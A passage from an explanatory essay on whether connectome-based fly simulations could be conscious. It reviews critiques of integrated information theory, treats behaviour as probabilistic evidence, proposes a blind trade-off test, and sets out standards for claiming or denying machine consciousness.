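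Shanahan adds a harsher case. Suppose Tononi could switch to the digital brain, undergo torture, and switch back with the memory erased, for a payment of $10,000. If IIT is right about computers, he would feel nothing during the torture and should accept. Shanahan doubts that even the most committed supporter would. He is probably right, but a refusal would prove little, because someone who is 95 per cent sure that the digital brain feels nothing still has good reason to turn down a 5 per cent chance of being tortured.

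His point about self-knowledge is harder to answer. Tononi does not discover that he is conscious by measuring his Φ. The causes that lead him to say "I am conscious" have the same functional form in his twin, and Φ plays no part in either case. So it is unclear why, on IIT, the statement would express knowledge when Tononi makes it and error when his twin does, or the reverse. A supporter can answer that Tononi's knowledge consists in having the experience, not in how he comes to report it. That answer is consistent, but it means that nobody's report, including Tononi's, can be used to check whether the theory has classified a machine correctly.

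Shanahan also assumes that on IIT the patient's consciousness would fade gradually, but the theory doesn't require this. Tononi and Koch predict that if someone slowly weakened the fibres between a person's two cerebral hemispheres, one mind would at some point split abruptly into two. A supporter of IIT could expect similar jumps during replacement, as the border of the main complex shifts. But the supporter could avoid gradual fading only by accepting these jumps, which Chalmers considered very unlikely.

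A simulated fly makes no claims about its own mind, so the puzzle about self-knowledge does not arise for it directly. The objection is still relevant to the fly because it weakens the general case for IIT's conclusion about computers. Shanahan would keep IIT's Φ as a measure that scientists can validate and doctors can use, but without the claim that it reveals what consciousness really is.

### Unfolding a loop

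*The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) uses the difference between structure and behaviour to argue that IIT cannot be a scientific theory. The argument relies on the fact, which Tononi and Koch accept, that a network without feedback can match the behaviour of one with feedback, at least to a close approximation and for a limited time, and still have a Φ of zero.

Kanai and Ma's two-variable loop makes a simple example. Its rule was *x*ₜ₊₁ = *y*ₜ and *y*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ ⊕ *u*ₜ, with output *x*. If both variables start at 0, substituting one rule into the other gives

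*x*ₜ = *u*ₜ₋₂ ⊕ *u*ₜ₋₄ ⊕ *u*ₜ₋₆ ⊕ …

and so on back to the start. An engineer can therefore replace the loop with a row of nine cells that pass the inputs along, and a tenth unit that combines the values in every second cell, beginning with the cell nearest the input. For the first ten steps the output is the same whatever the inputs are. With the input held fixed, the loop has a φₛ of 2 ibits. The row has none, because no signal ever returns to an earlier cell.

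Unfolding Shiu's fly brain model would take far more units. If a program updates the model every tenth of a millisecond, unfolding one simulated second would take 10,000 successive copies of the network, or about 1.3 billion units. Doerig and colleagues agree that unfolded brains are impractical. They think animals have feedback because it saves space and energy inside a small skull, which would also explain why measures related to Φ track consciousness in people.

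Their argument has four premises:

1. Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements that rest on what people report.
2. Every system with feedback has a counterpart without feedback that has the same inputs and outputs, and the reverse is also true.
3. No experiment can tell the two apart unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Researchers cannot treat those internal workings as a sign of consciousness in advance, because they are still trying to find out how the two are related.

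They argue that this leaves IIT with a dilemma. If the network without feedback can be conscious, IIT is false. If IIT's supporters insist that it is unconscious even though it passes every test that the network with feedback passes, the theory cannot be tested. The same dilemma applies to recurrent processing theory.

Doerig and colleagues also describe a patient much like the one in Klatzmann and Doerig's thought experiment. An implant without feedback replaces the hearing regions of her brain, receiving and sending the same spikes as they did. She still says that the rain sounds like music, even if IIT implies that her experience of sound has changed.

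### A reply, and its price

The most effective answer is in *When philosophical nuance matters* (Usher, Negro and colleagues, 2023), which argues that the unfolding argument would rule out functionalist theories along with IIT. Functionalists identify a headache with a state that has certain relations to inputs, outputs and other internal states, and two systems can behave alike but differ in those relations.

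A lookup table could in principle give the same answers as a person without broadcasting any information, so global workspace theory, taken strictly, implies that it is not conscious. No behavioural experiment could confirm that either. Doerig and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that a network keeps its workspace when it is unfolded. They sketch a network that broadcasts information by copying each layer into the next. But this shows only that some networks without feedback have a workspace, not that every system with the right behaviour has one.

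Usher and colleagues conclude that the premises express a behaviourist method, and that scientists should use brain data and first-person experience alongside behaviour. They recommend testing theories on people rather than on systems very different from us. This keeps IIT viable as a hypothesis about the human brain. A researcher who finds that her own experience changes when a brain region drops out of the main complex has relevant evidence, even if an unfolded twin would have said the same words.

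This defence gives much less support to a verdict on a simulated fly. In people, feedback, function and living tissue occur together, so studies of sleep and anaesthesia cannot easily show which of them consciousness requires. A computer simulation separates them. Tononi and Koch want to confirm the theory in healthy adults, extend it to monkeys that can give similar reports, and only then apply it to machines. That order is sensible, but when it comes to machines, supporters of rival theories would interpret the same human evidence differently. IIT's claim that the laptop lacks the fly's experience is therefore only as well supported as its claim that causal structure is what matters for consciousness.

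### Whether a physical system has one Φ

IIT can be tested on a computer only if the computer has a definite Φ. Adam Barrett and Pedro Mediano argued in 2019 that Φ is not well defined for physical systems in general. Calculating Φ requires a list of separate, equally weighted states, and continuous quantities such as voltages are not inherently divided into such states.

The two-unit loop shows what can go wrong. Let each unit hold a voltage and copy the other's exactly, and let a researcher sort the voltages into *k* levels. The calculation then gives

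φₛ = 2 × log₂ *k*,

which is 2 ibits for two levels, 4 for four and 20 for 1,024. IIT's rule is to choose the description with the highest φₛ, but here a finer description always gives a higher value. In a real circuit noise would put a stop to this, because the next level becomes uncertain once the levels are narrow enough. The problem of equal weights would remain. Equal steps of voltage are not equal steps of stored energy, and physics does not dictate which of them to count as equal.

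Marshall and colleagues, who defend IIT, instead describe the world as a set of discrete on-off units and treat the transition table as the result of an ideal experiment on them. This description seems to suit a digital computer better than a brain, since engineers design logic gates to settle at one of two voltages. But IIT does not let the designer choose the units. The researcher must also check finer descriptions, including those in which voltages vary continuously. Until IIT has a rule for continuous values, a Φ calculated for a real machine describes a simplified model of that machine.

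### Grids that outscore people

Another objection is that Φ, even if well defined, gives implausible values. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised it in a 2014 blog post (Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*). He notes that Tononi accepts that a thermostat is slightly conscious, but he worries more that some simple systems have an enormous Φ. Grids of XOR gates, which carry out the ⊕ operation in Kanai and Ma's loop, can reach any value of Φ if they are large enough, as can certain sparse but well-connected networks called expanders. Such a grid does nothing that anyone would call intelligent, yet the theory implies that a large enough one would be more conscious than any human.

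Tononi agreed that these systems can have an arbitrarily high Φ, and accepted that a suitable grid would be conscious. In IIT 4.0, the six-unit lattice with a Φ of 11,452 ibits shows the same tendency on a small scale. Accepting a conscious grid is consistent with Tononi and Koch's warning that behaviour is a poor guide to consciousness in machines. Given that warning, it would be hard for them to reject a grid because it shows no intelligent behaviour. But Aaronson's readers may reasonably treat the conscious grid as evidence against the theory, just as many would reject a theory of heat that made ice hotter than the sun. The dispute depends on how much an intuition about unfamiliar objects should count against a theory whose support comes from human brains.

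The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* points out that, if IIT is true, engineers could design AI systems with as much consciousness as they liked. Doerig and colleagues describe a way to do this without changing what a system does. The engineer inserts a high-Φ device into a network that has no feedback, then adds layers that exactly undo the device's effect on the signals. According to IIT, the choice of device would also determine the experience, so a machine could report seeing a cat while experiencing the smell of ham.

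This trick could quickly give a fly robot an enormous Φ without changing how it walks, grooms or feeds. Any experience would belong to the added grid, though, and need not concern sugar, dust or flight. So even under IIT, a high Φ somewhere in a machine is no reason to think that the simulated animal feels anything.

### Who can use a Φ value, and for what

People who accept IIT can use a value calculated from a wiring diagram as a rough prediction about the living animal, or about a physical network that someone might build. To judge a running simulation, they need the units, states and connections of the hardware it runs on. They also have to take the high scores of grids as seriously as the low scores of laptops, since both come from the same principles.

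Someone who rejects IIT may still find Φ useful for measuring how tightly a network's parts depend on one another. It could help to explain why animats with few parts evolve feedback, or how a fly's brain changes under anaesthesia. Shanahan suggests that a modified Φ, applied to functional organisation, might help to identify the systems we are inclined to call conscious. On that proposal, the simulated wiring would be the right thing to measure, but the measure would be part of a functionalist theory and could not be justified by appeal to IIT.

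Suppose, for illustration, that an undecided reader gives IIT a probability of 0.2. If IIT is true, she thinks the chance that a laptop hosts a fly's experience is practically zero, and the chance for a chip with one circuit per neuron is 0.5. If IIT is false, she gives both machines a chance of 0.05. Her total for the laptop is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, and her total for the chip is 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14. If she then learns that the fly's wiring diagram has ten times the Φ she expected, her figure for the chip may rise. Her figure for the laptop should stay at 0.04, because under IIT the laptop's experience depends on its transistors, and the rival theories she has in mind do not use Φ.

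## Behaviour of the model as evidence

Under integrated information theory, behaviour is almost no evidence of consciousness, but most people who wonder whether a simulated fly is conscious start with what it does. They watch it stop to clean its antennae, or stumble about under fire in the video game Doom, and ask whether something that acts like this could feel nothing. The strength of this evidence depends largely on why the model acts as it does.

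### The likelihood ratio

A behaviour is evidence of consciousness only if it is likelier in a conscious system than in an unconscious one. The likelihood ratio states how much likelier:

LR = P(behaviour | conscious) ÷ P(behaviour | not conscious)

A reader can update a probability *p* by converting it to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio, and converting the result back to a probability. Suppose she gives bees a probability of 0.5 of being conscious, which is odds of 1. If she considers the bumblebees' trade-off between heat and sugar three times as likely in a conscious bee as in an unconscious one, her odds rise to 3 and her probability to 0.75.

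Grooming by Eon's simulated fly is weak evidence that it is conscious, because the mechanism works the same way whether or not the fly feels an itch. According to Eon Systems, virtual dust activates neurons that are enough to make a living fly groom. A trained controller moves the legs. Allowing for occasional glitches, someone might expect grooming with a probability of 0.98 if the fly is conscious and 0.97 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then 1.01, which raises a prior probability of consciousness of 0.03 to 0.0303.

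The video also shows walking and feeding, but more behaviours of this kind add little evidence. Ten behaviours, each with a ratio of 1.01, would have a combined ratio of about 1.1. Even that figure assumes they are independent, and several rely on the same trained controllers.

A programmer can inspect every equation in a simulation without knowing what its 166,000 neurons do together. The model's behaviour can reveal an inner process that nobody could have identified from the wiring, such as the one in Klein and Barron's theory that keeps the values of food and safety separate until the animal chooses.

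Behaviour of this kind can count for no more than the process it reveals. Suppose a judge thinks that half of all conscious fly models would have such a process, and a tenth of unconscious ones. Suppose also that the behaviour is *r* times as likely in a model with the process as in one without it, and that consciousness makes no other difference to the behaviour. Then

LR = (0.5*r* + 0.5) ÷ (0.1*r* + 0.9).

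If simple programs produce the behaviour just as easily, *r* and the ratio are both 1. The ratio rises to 3.6 when *r* is 20, and it never exceeds 5, however large *r* becomes.

### The gaming problem

Jonathan Birch and the philosopher Kristin Andrews described what they call the gaming problem in chatbots. A chatbot learns from an enormous amount of human writing, so it can describe feelings fluently whether or not it has any. More generally, a marker of consciousness loses its value as evidence when a system shows it because somebody built or trained it to, even if nobody intended to deceive. In fly models, the problem can come from training, the body controller or the viewer.

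In one video, a fly plays Beat Saber, a game in which players slash at blocks in time to music. Its play suggests attention and anticipation, but the demo's creator admits that it is overtrained on one track, as Mineault reported. The training adjusted the system until it matched that track, so we would expect an unconscious system to succeed on it too. Qubit also mentions a fly that somebody taught to solve a Rubik's Cube, and another that somebody taught to pass the skill on to other flies. Flies did not evolve to solve Rubik's Cubes, so the skill presumably comes much more from the training or the added code than from the fly.

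A body controller can supply the behaviour even when the simulated brain is completely wrong for the body. In the experiment mentioned earlier, from *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) used a roundworm's wiring to drive the body of a fly. They connected 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random. A separate artificial network learned, by trial and error, to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators in the fly's legs. The result walks very realistically, although a real fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total.

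The simulated worm neurons also fired in a regular rhythm as the fly walked. This rhythm came from the leg sensors, which sent back a signal that repeated with every stride, but someone looking only at the recordings might have concluded that the worm's brain produced it. Brunton and colleagues expect that a randomly connected network could replace the worm's wiring, because all the learning happens in the decoder. In its assessment, the journal calls the evidence for their basic claim solid but asks for more extensive analyses.

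The digital sphinx work appeared two weeks after Eon announced its "uploaded" fly, and The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* discusses both. Eon's fly is less arbitrary than the sphinx because its builders read out neurons with known roles in living flies, but its most lifelike movements also come from trained controllers.

Viewers can read feelings into the model's behaviour. In the Super Mario 64 video, Mario keeps jumping into a wall, and Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026) found no sign that the fly had understood the game. A viewer who already pictures a trapped insect may see panic. One person built a "fly heaven" out of pity, but a meadow is better for the network than a dungeon only if it activates different neurons and some of those neurons have something to do with feeling.

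A model's success is as easy to over-interpret as its distress. In a project called Stonkfly, Wormuth also gave a simulated fly 100 dollars to trade bitcoin. According to Qubit, the program shows the price chart to the fly's two eyes, then activates fifteen reward neurons after a gain or two aversive neurons after a loss. After a day the fly was a dollar ahead, but a program that traded at random would also be ahead about half the time, before fees.

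### DOOMFLY and the punishment signal

Wormuth's Doom project, DOOMFLY, tries to make the fly learn. In the post quoted by Gizmodo, he calls the stimulus to the two PPL101 dopamine cells "reinforcement". According to PlayGround.ru, this stimulus changes the strength of almost 4,200 connections onto MBON11, an output neuron of the mushroom body. The project therefore has a learning rule, which Shiu and colleagues' model lacks, and the rule acts on the part of the brain where living flies learn what to avoid.

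So far it has not produced the expected result. According to PlayGround.ru, Wormuth himself warned that there is no evidence yet of the fly learning to survive longer, and that an earlier version failed tests of whether it could acquire a conditioned response.

The visual input is one likely cause. The program turns brightness into signals for 3,335 eye cells and colour into signals for 811 more. *Fly Rig Anatomy* reports that a constant drive of 12 millivolts keeps the next layer active. That is enough to make a cell fire about 50 times a second in front of a blank screen, yet the biological outputs stay silent. Most of the mushroom body's input comes from smell in any case, which Doom doesn't provide, and a punishment signal can't teach a fly to avoid something if its learning cells receive no input about it.

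A test for associative learning must compare punishment that follows a cue with punishment that comes without it. The simulated fly of Minnick and colleagues passed this test only in the variant with one class of synapse turned down. In that variant, none of the 20 flies punished in the presence of an odour later reached the odour's source, while all 20 flies punished without it did. This is associative learning, but it results from a rule that weakens any synapse active during punishment, and the rule would have the same effect in a network that nobody thinks can feel anything.

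The failed checks are not strong evidence against feeling either, since an animal could feel pain and learn nothing from it. But they do leave little reason to call the stimulus in DOOMFLY "punishment". It has not been shown to change what the fly does, and it signals a drop in a number in the game rather than tissue damage.

### Trade-offs between harm and reward

Some behaviours are stronger evidence of consciousness in animals because simple mechanisms are less likely to produce them. Trade-offs are one example, but a simple mechanism can still produce what looks like a trade-off. In the network of Minnick and colleagues, strong sugar input makes the feeding neuron MN9 fire 1.9 times a second. Adding moderate bitter input reduces this to 0.76, and strong bitter input reduces it to 0.02, as if the fly were weighing a good taste against a bad one. The suppression disappeared when the team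 scrambled only the bitter neurons' outgoing connections, so it depends on the fly's particular wiring, but it is still just one pathway inhibiting another. The same explanation may account for the worm that crosses a copper barrier.

The bumblebees did more than this because they used remembered colours to decide whether a hot feeder was worth visiting. To do the same, a model would need cues whose value it has learned, separate signals for harm and reward, and bodily needs that change how much each matters. Shiu's model and Eon's can't learn the cues because they have no plasticity. The fly model of Minnick and colleagues can learn to avoid an odour, but it has no hunger.

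Living flies do not ordinarily neglect food or endure electric shocks for a reward, according to *Flies neglect food and endure shocks to seek a dopamine reward*, from Oxford's Centre for Neural Circuits and Behaviour. But hungry flies did both to reach an odour that researchers had paired with artificial stimulation of certain dopamine reward neurons. These neurons' normal signals depend on the kind of reward and the fly's state. A simulated fly that walks through shocks to reach a reward may therefore just have a badly adjusted reward circuit. A gradual change in its choices as the reward, the harm and its hunger change would be better evidence.

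### Learning across a gap, and learning without a limit

In trace conditioning, an animal learns that one event predicts another despite a gap between them. Experiments on people make this relevant to consciousness. Robert Clark and Larry Squire reported in 1998 that when a sound ended some time before a puff of air, volunteers learned to blink at the sound only if they had noticed the connection. When the sound lasted until the puff, they learned whether or not they had noticed it. Other researchers have disputed how general this difference is.

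To link a cue with a later event, a model needs something that outlasts the cue. In the learning rule of Minnick and colleagues, each synapse keeps a trace of recent activity that fades with a time constant of 200 milliseconds. The proportion left after a gap of *t* seconds is e^(−*t*/0.2), or 37 per cent after 0.2 seconds, 0.7 per cent after one second and 0.005 per cent after two. The model could hardly connect an odour with a punishment two seconds later, whereas living flies can learn such associations across gaps of several seconds.

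This would be easy to fix, but the result would be easy to misread. If a programmer changed the time constant to 10 seconds, 82 per cent of the trace would remain after two seconds, and the fly might pass the test because of one number in the code. Even the unadjusted network could pass because of a fault, since its memory cells, the Kenyon cells, never fall silent and would still be active when a late punishment arrived. Only a comparison with punishment given without a cue would reveal the mistake.

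The neurobiologist Simona Ginsburg and the evolutionary theorist Eva Jablonka set a higher standard, *unlimited associative learning*, from which Becerra and colleagues took most of their hallmarks for the worm. Ginsburg and Jablonka regard simple conditioning as too limited to indicate consciousness. An animal that meets their standard could keep learning new things all its life without running out. They argue that such learning requires several capacities that many theorists associate with consciousness, including binding features into wholes, selective attention, and memory that links events over time.

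The table breaks the standard into four abilities. Any model whose synapses never change fails on all of them.

| Ability | What a model needs | Learning fly of Minnick and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about a combination as a whole | Cells that respond differently to the combination and to its parts | Not tested, and doubtful |
| Building one association on another | A learned cue that can trigger the teaching signal itself | No: the signal comes from outside |
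| Connecting events across a gap | A trace that outlasts the cue | Only across very short gaps |
| Revising a learned value | Synapses that can recover their strength | No: the rule only weakens them |

The first row is doubtful because learning spreads readily between similar odours. A fly's odour receptors feed into separate channels. In the adjusted network, an untrained odour that shared three of its five channels with the trained one showed 70 to 96 per cent of the training effect. Each part of a mixture shares all its channels with the mixture, so a fly punished for the mixture would probably avoid the parts too, rather than treat the combination as something new.

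Minnick and colleagues suggest letting the network's own dopamine neurons provide the teaching signal. Because these neurons receive feedback from the mushroom body's outputs, one association might then build on another. But an engineer who added all four abilities one by one to pass the test would recreate the gaming problem. Ginsburg and Jablonka's standard is still harder to game than most, because testers can keep inventing combinations the engineer did not foresee.

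### Agents built to feel

Some researchers start from a theory of feeling and build an agent to fit it, without copying an animal. The neuropsychologist Mark Solms proposed such a project in *The Hidden Spring* (2021). He argues that consciousness fundamentally consists of feelings, which register how well a creature is meeting its needs when it isn't sure what to do. On this view, a small artificial agent with several needs and a sense of its own uncertainty might feel something, even if it could do or say very little.

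*Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) describes a similar agent. It acts to reduce its *expected free energy*, which is high when the agent expects to end up far from the states it prefers or to remain uncertain. The paper uses a test called hedonic place preference, which comes from animal research. If a zebrafish keeps returning to where it received a drug that does not nourish it, researchers infer that the fish liked the drug's effect.

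In the agent's world, one location offers "cocaine", which registers as good but satisfies no need. The agent keeps going back there because it wrongly infers that it is getting closer to its preferred state. It stops once its unmet needs outweigh the misleading signal. According to the paper, a "zombie" agent with no felt uncertainty would detect the lack of nutrition and stop going at once.

But the paper also concedes that a zombie with a faulty sensor could pass, so passing alone gives no concrete information about an agent's subjectivity. For example, suppose that in a program a few lines long, real and estimated energy both start at 10 and fall by 1 at every step, but a taste sensor adds 2 to the estimate whenever the program visits the cocaine. After four visits, the estimate is 14 and the real value is 6. The program keeps going back until an alarm sounds at a real value of 3, after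 seven visits, and then it looks for food. It has shown the preference and later abandoned it, but hardly anyone would say that it enjoyed the cocaine.

The comparison with the well-informed zombie is also unfair, because that zombie behaves differently as a result of having better information about nutrition. Its behaviour would not show whether uncertainty is felt. A more useful experiment would leave the misleading sensor in place and remove only the agent's monitoring of its own uncertainty, which the theory connects with feeling. If the preference survived, the monitoring would not be its cause. If the preference disappeared, that would show that the monitoring at least contributes to it.

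The case that such an agent is conscious therefore rests almost entirely on the theory behind it. Someone who accepts the theory has reason to think the agent may be conscious as soon as she knows how it works. For her, the place preference is mainly evidence that the program runs as designed.

### A trade-off test for a simulated fly

The best way to get evidence from a fly model's behaviour is to test it on choices its builders could not have prepared it for. No current model is ready for the experiment below. A builder would first have to add hunger, let the network's own dopamine neurons signal reward and punishment, and use a learning rule that can strengthen synapses as well as weaken them. The adjusted network of Minnick and colleagues, in which few Kenyon cells fire without an odour, would be a sensible starting point. The new constants should come from recordings of living flies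 where possible.

The experiment has four steps:

1. Teach the simulated fly eight odours, one at a time. Four predict sugar of increasing strength and four predict increasing heat. The fly never meets two odours together during training.
2. Place one odour from each group at the same source, with no sugar or heat, so that only learned values can guide the fly. Record whether it goes to the source or turns away.
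3. Repeat this for all 16 combinations at three levels of hunger, which makes 48 conditions, with 100 simulated flies in each.
4. Ask another laboratory to put living flies through the same 48 conditions. It gives the builder the results for 12 of them, for final adjustments, and keeps the other 36 secret until the builder has submitted the model's choices.

The score is the difference between the percentages of simulated and living flies that go to the source, averaged over the 36 secret conditions. If 70 per cent of living flies and 62 per cent of simulated flies go, the difference for that condition is 8 points. A reasonable pass mark would be an average of 10 points or less, since with 100 flies the standard error of each percentage is up to 5 points. The teams should fix the pass mark in advance and keep to it. Minnick and colleagues set an example by reporting that one steering neuron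 missed their threshold by 0.004 spikes a second.

The living flies have to be tested first, because they might not trade off heat against sugar at all under these conditions. There would then be nothing to compare the model with.

Scrambled networks should go through the same training, adjustments and tests as the unscrambled network, with the same senses and body. The body controller may turn a signal from the network into steps, but it must not do the weighing and should receive no information about which odour predicts what.

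The other rival is a plain controller, a short program that uses the learned sugar and heat values, the hunger level and a few adjustable numbers, which its programmer fits to the same 12 conditions. One version should add the scores for food and safety, and another should multiply them. As in the example of the bee and the flowers, no weighted sum can rank a balanced source, scored (4, 4) for food and safety, above both (10, 0) and (0, 10). An adding program that goes to the balanced source must therefore also go to at least one of the extremes. A multiplying program scores the balanced source 16 and the extremes 0, so it can go to the balanced source alone. If living flies also go only to the balanced source, that rules out the adding program but not the multiplying one. The connectome model therefore has to outperform both over the full set of conditions.

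Lesions can then show where the weighing happens. Cutting the heat signal to the dopamine neurons during training should make the fly ignore the heat odours but still respond to the sugar ones. Cutting the hunger signal should make its choices the same at all three levels of hunger. Removing the mushroom body should abolish the learned preferences but leave walking intact. As a control, researchers should also remove the same number of randomly chosen neurons. When Minnick and colleagues removed the 4,608 neurons of the mushroom body, none of their flies reached any of the three odour sources in one arena. After a random lesion of the same size, the flies reached 2.55 on average. The random lesion slowed the leg neurons by 15 per cent, so researchers need to measure walking separately. Recordings from the intact network should show whether the values of food and safety stay separate until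 the fly chooses.

The table gives invented probabilities for four possible results, depending on whether the model has a process like the one Klein and Barron describe. The ratios follow from the earlier formula, and the last column is for a judge whose starting probability is 0.03.

| Result on the secret conditions | Chance with the process | Chance without it | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
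|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model misses the pass mark | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.021 |
| It passes, but so do scrambled networks | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.030 |
| It beats scrambled networks, but a plain controller does as well or the lesions and recordings don't fit | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.2 | 0.036 |
| It beats every rival, and the lesions and recordings fit | 0.40 | 0.02 | 3.6 | 0.10 |

Only the last result should much change a fair judge's estimate of the chance that the model is conscious, raising it from about one in thirty to one in ten. The size of this increase depends on her assumption that the process is five times as common in conscious models as in unconscious ones. A judge who thinks it equally common in both would get a ratio of 1 in every row. No result would change the estimate of someone who is certain that no program can have experiences, because zero multiplied by any ratio is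 still zero.

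## Standards for claiming or denying consciousness

The judge in the trade-off test began with a probability of 0.03 that the model was conscious. A figure like that can come from the three claims behind "the simulated fly is conscious". Suppose another judge gives the animal claim, that living flies are conscious, a probability of 0.3. If it is true, she gives the copying claim, that the model keeps whatever makes flies conscious, 0.05. If both are true, she gives the computer claim, that running the right computation is enough, 0.4. The probability that all three hold is

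0.3 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.006,

or about one in 170. The figures are invented and no experiment has measured any of them, but they help to show which doubts matter most. The table changes one at a time.

| Claim | Her figure | Product with a lower figure | Product with a higher figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0.3 | 0.002 (at 0.1) | 0.018 (at 0.9) |
| Copying | 0.05 | 0.0006 (at 0.005) | 0.06 (at 0.5) |
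| Computer | 0.4 | 0.0015 (at 0.1) | 0.0135 (at 0.9) |

The estimate for the copying claim can rise the most because it starts so low. Multiplying the three lower figures gives 0.00005, and multiplying the three higher ones gives 0.405. Two people who agree about everything the program does can therefore have estimates that differ by a factor of 8,100.

The network might also be conscious because of its own organisation, whether or not it copies a conscious animal. Suppose the judge keeps 0.4 for the computer claim whatever she thinks of the other two. Where that claim is true but the route through the fly fails, she gives the network a chance of 0.01 of having a suitable organisation anyway. Where the claim is false, she gives the machine a chance of 0.001 of being conscious for some physical reason, as IIT allows. Her total is

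0.006 + (0.4 − 0.006) × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0105,

or about one in 95.

More than two fifths of this total does not depend on whether flies feel. A scrambled copy of the network would keep most of that share, unless the scrambling also destroyed the organisation that mattered. If the judge came to favour a theory that requires little more than feedback loops, she might raise the 0.01 to 0.1. Her total would then be 0.046, mostly because the theory is easy to satisfy. Anyone who publishes a single probability should therefore also publish its parts.

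### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the three figures is correct only if the judge set each one on the assumption that the earlier claims are true. She may have given the copying claim 0.05 partly because the model has no living cells. If she then gave the computer claim 0.4 because living cells may be necessary, she counted the same doubt twice. If the copying claim would be 0.1 without that doubt, the product should be 0.012, twice her original figure.

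Treating related markers as independent can cause the opposite error, making consciousness seem more probable than the evidence supports. Imagine a simulated fly that learns to avoid an odour and then learns to avoid a colour. Each result might have a likelihood ratio of 3 on its own. If the two are independent, the combined ratio is 9, which raises the judge's probability that the fly is conscious from 0.0105 to 0.087. But if one learning rule produces both results, a fly that passes the first test will nearly always pass the second, suppose with a probability of 0.95 if it is conscious and 0.90 if it is not. The second result then has a ratio of only 1.06, and the two results together raise the judge's probability to only 0.033.

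### What a positive claim needs

Anyone who claims a model is conscious should first publish its code, including the part that connects the brain to the body. Without it, nobody else can scramble the wiring or remove the trained controllers. Eon Systems left that part out when it released its code.

The claim also needs an audit of the model's fidelity, such as the five questions applied earlier to the fly models. Eon Systems announced in March 2026 that it was drafting a framework for specifying the fidelity of brain emulations and uploads, and expected to share it in the "medium-term future". The company does not appear to have published it yet. Such a framework would have to specify what a model must be faithful to. Eon Systems' *Announcement* (2026), from two days earlier, promised that a successful high-fidelity upload of a person "should feel like you", which a score for behaviour alone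 could not establish.

A philosophical paper, *Duplicating the Brain*, sets a stricter standard. It argues that a simulation shares only a mathematical structure with the brain, while a duplicate also has the same relevant measurable properties and causal processes. Functionalists will reply that sharing the right structure is enough for consciousness. An audit can list what the model shares with the fly, so that both sides work from the same description, but it can't settle the dispute.

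Anyone who claims that a model is conscious must name a theory of consciousness and say which of the model's features satisfy it. Otherwise they can pick whichever criterion the model meets, citing recurrence when it lacks a global workspace and embodiment when it lacks learning. The theory also determines whether to examine the running program or the hardware. Integrated information theory, for example, requires examining the hardware.

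Any marker used to claim or deny consciousness should first have worked on less disputed cases. *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness* (2026) builds on a strategy that Tim Bayne and colleagues proposed in 2024. Researchers start with cases where everyone agrees, move to similar ones and then to stranger ones, and revise their confidence as different tests agree or conflict. The 2026 paper adds a provisional way of comparing systems by physical make-up, causal organisation and kind of activity. A simulated fly differs from a living one in all three respects, so if a marker present in living flies disappeared in the simulation, nobody would know which difference was responsible. Testing the marker on systems that differ from flies in only one respect would help, though applying it to untested cases will always require some extrapolation.

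A researcher should register her criteria before seeing the results, as Kopel did for his connectome test. Kopel also recorded digital fingerprints of his code and input files so that any later change would be detectable. His work also shows why rival explanations need careful testing. When he shuffled the neurons' connections but kept the number of synapses between each pair of cell types, the network reproduced every value he had measured for the heading system. Coarser shuffles removed the effect. Readers therefore learn little from a report that a result "survived scrambling" or "failed when scrambled" unless they know what the scrambling preserved.

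For embodied models, the obvious rival explanation is that the body controller produces the behaviour. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, argues that in a set-up like Eon's even random numbers could produce what looks like fly behaviour. Feeding random numbers into the body would be an easy test, and a claim made without it would not deserve much attention.

Finally, another group should repeat the result with its own code. Kopel's third animal was a new test of his hypothesis, but he ran the analysis himself, so the same mistaken assumption could have affected the results from all three animals.

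### What a denial needs

People who flatly deny consciousness need to give the same kind of justification as people who claim it. Nobody needs an experiment to doubt that a toaster feels pain, and a person who starts with a low probability can reasonably ask the other side for evidence. But critics often defend the claim "this fly is not conscious" with arguments that support only the weaker claim "I have seen no good evidence that this fly is conscious."

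By the judge's figures, each kind of denial still leaves some chance that the network is conscious. If the objection that a wiring map leaves out brain activity reduced the copying claim to zero, her total would fall from 0.0105 to 0.0046, which is the chance that the network is conscious without copying the fly. Accepting Bhat's "simply a program" objection would rule out the computer claim and leave only the 0.001 for the machine's physical make-up, which a denier would also have to exclude to reach zero.

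For most purposes, a probability of 0.001 is close enough to zero to be summarized as "almost certainly not conscious". But anyone who makes that claim should say that their certainty comes from a view about computation, and that people who reject the view will get a different answer from the same facts.

Someone who denies that a system is conscious should also state what evidence would count against the denial. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) holds that only a system with an autopoietic (self-maintaining) boundary can be a subject of experience. It tries to meet this standard by predicting that if a person's neurons were gradually replaced with functionally identical silicon, she would become increasingly depersonalised even though her behaviour stayed the same. If she behaved as before and reported no change, that would be evidence against the view.

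The paper is right to state this, but the test is flawed. If the chips were functionally identical to her neurons, as in Chalmers's thought experiment, her reports would stay the same whatever she experienced, so any fully successful replacement would count against the view. A supporter could avoid this only by rejecting her reports as evidence, which would leave no test, or by finding something in living neurons that silicon could not reproduce.

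### The dispute over DishBrain

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) set off a public dispute, largely over the word "sentience". The paper described a system called DishBrain. The researchers grew about 800,000 brain cells from mouse embryos, or roughly a million derived from human stem cells, on a chip covered with electrodes. Eight electrodes stimulated the cells according to the position of the ball in a simple version of the arcade game Pong, and the cells' activity in other areas moved the paddle up or down. When the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes delivered the same brief burst. When it missed, the cells received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation.

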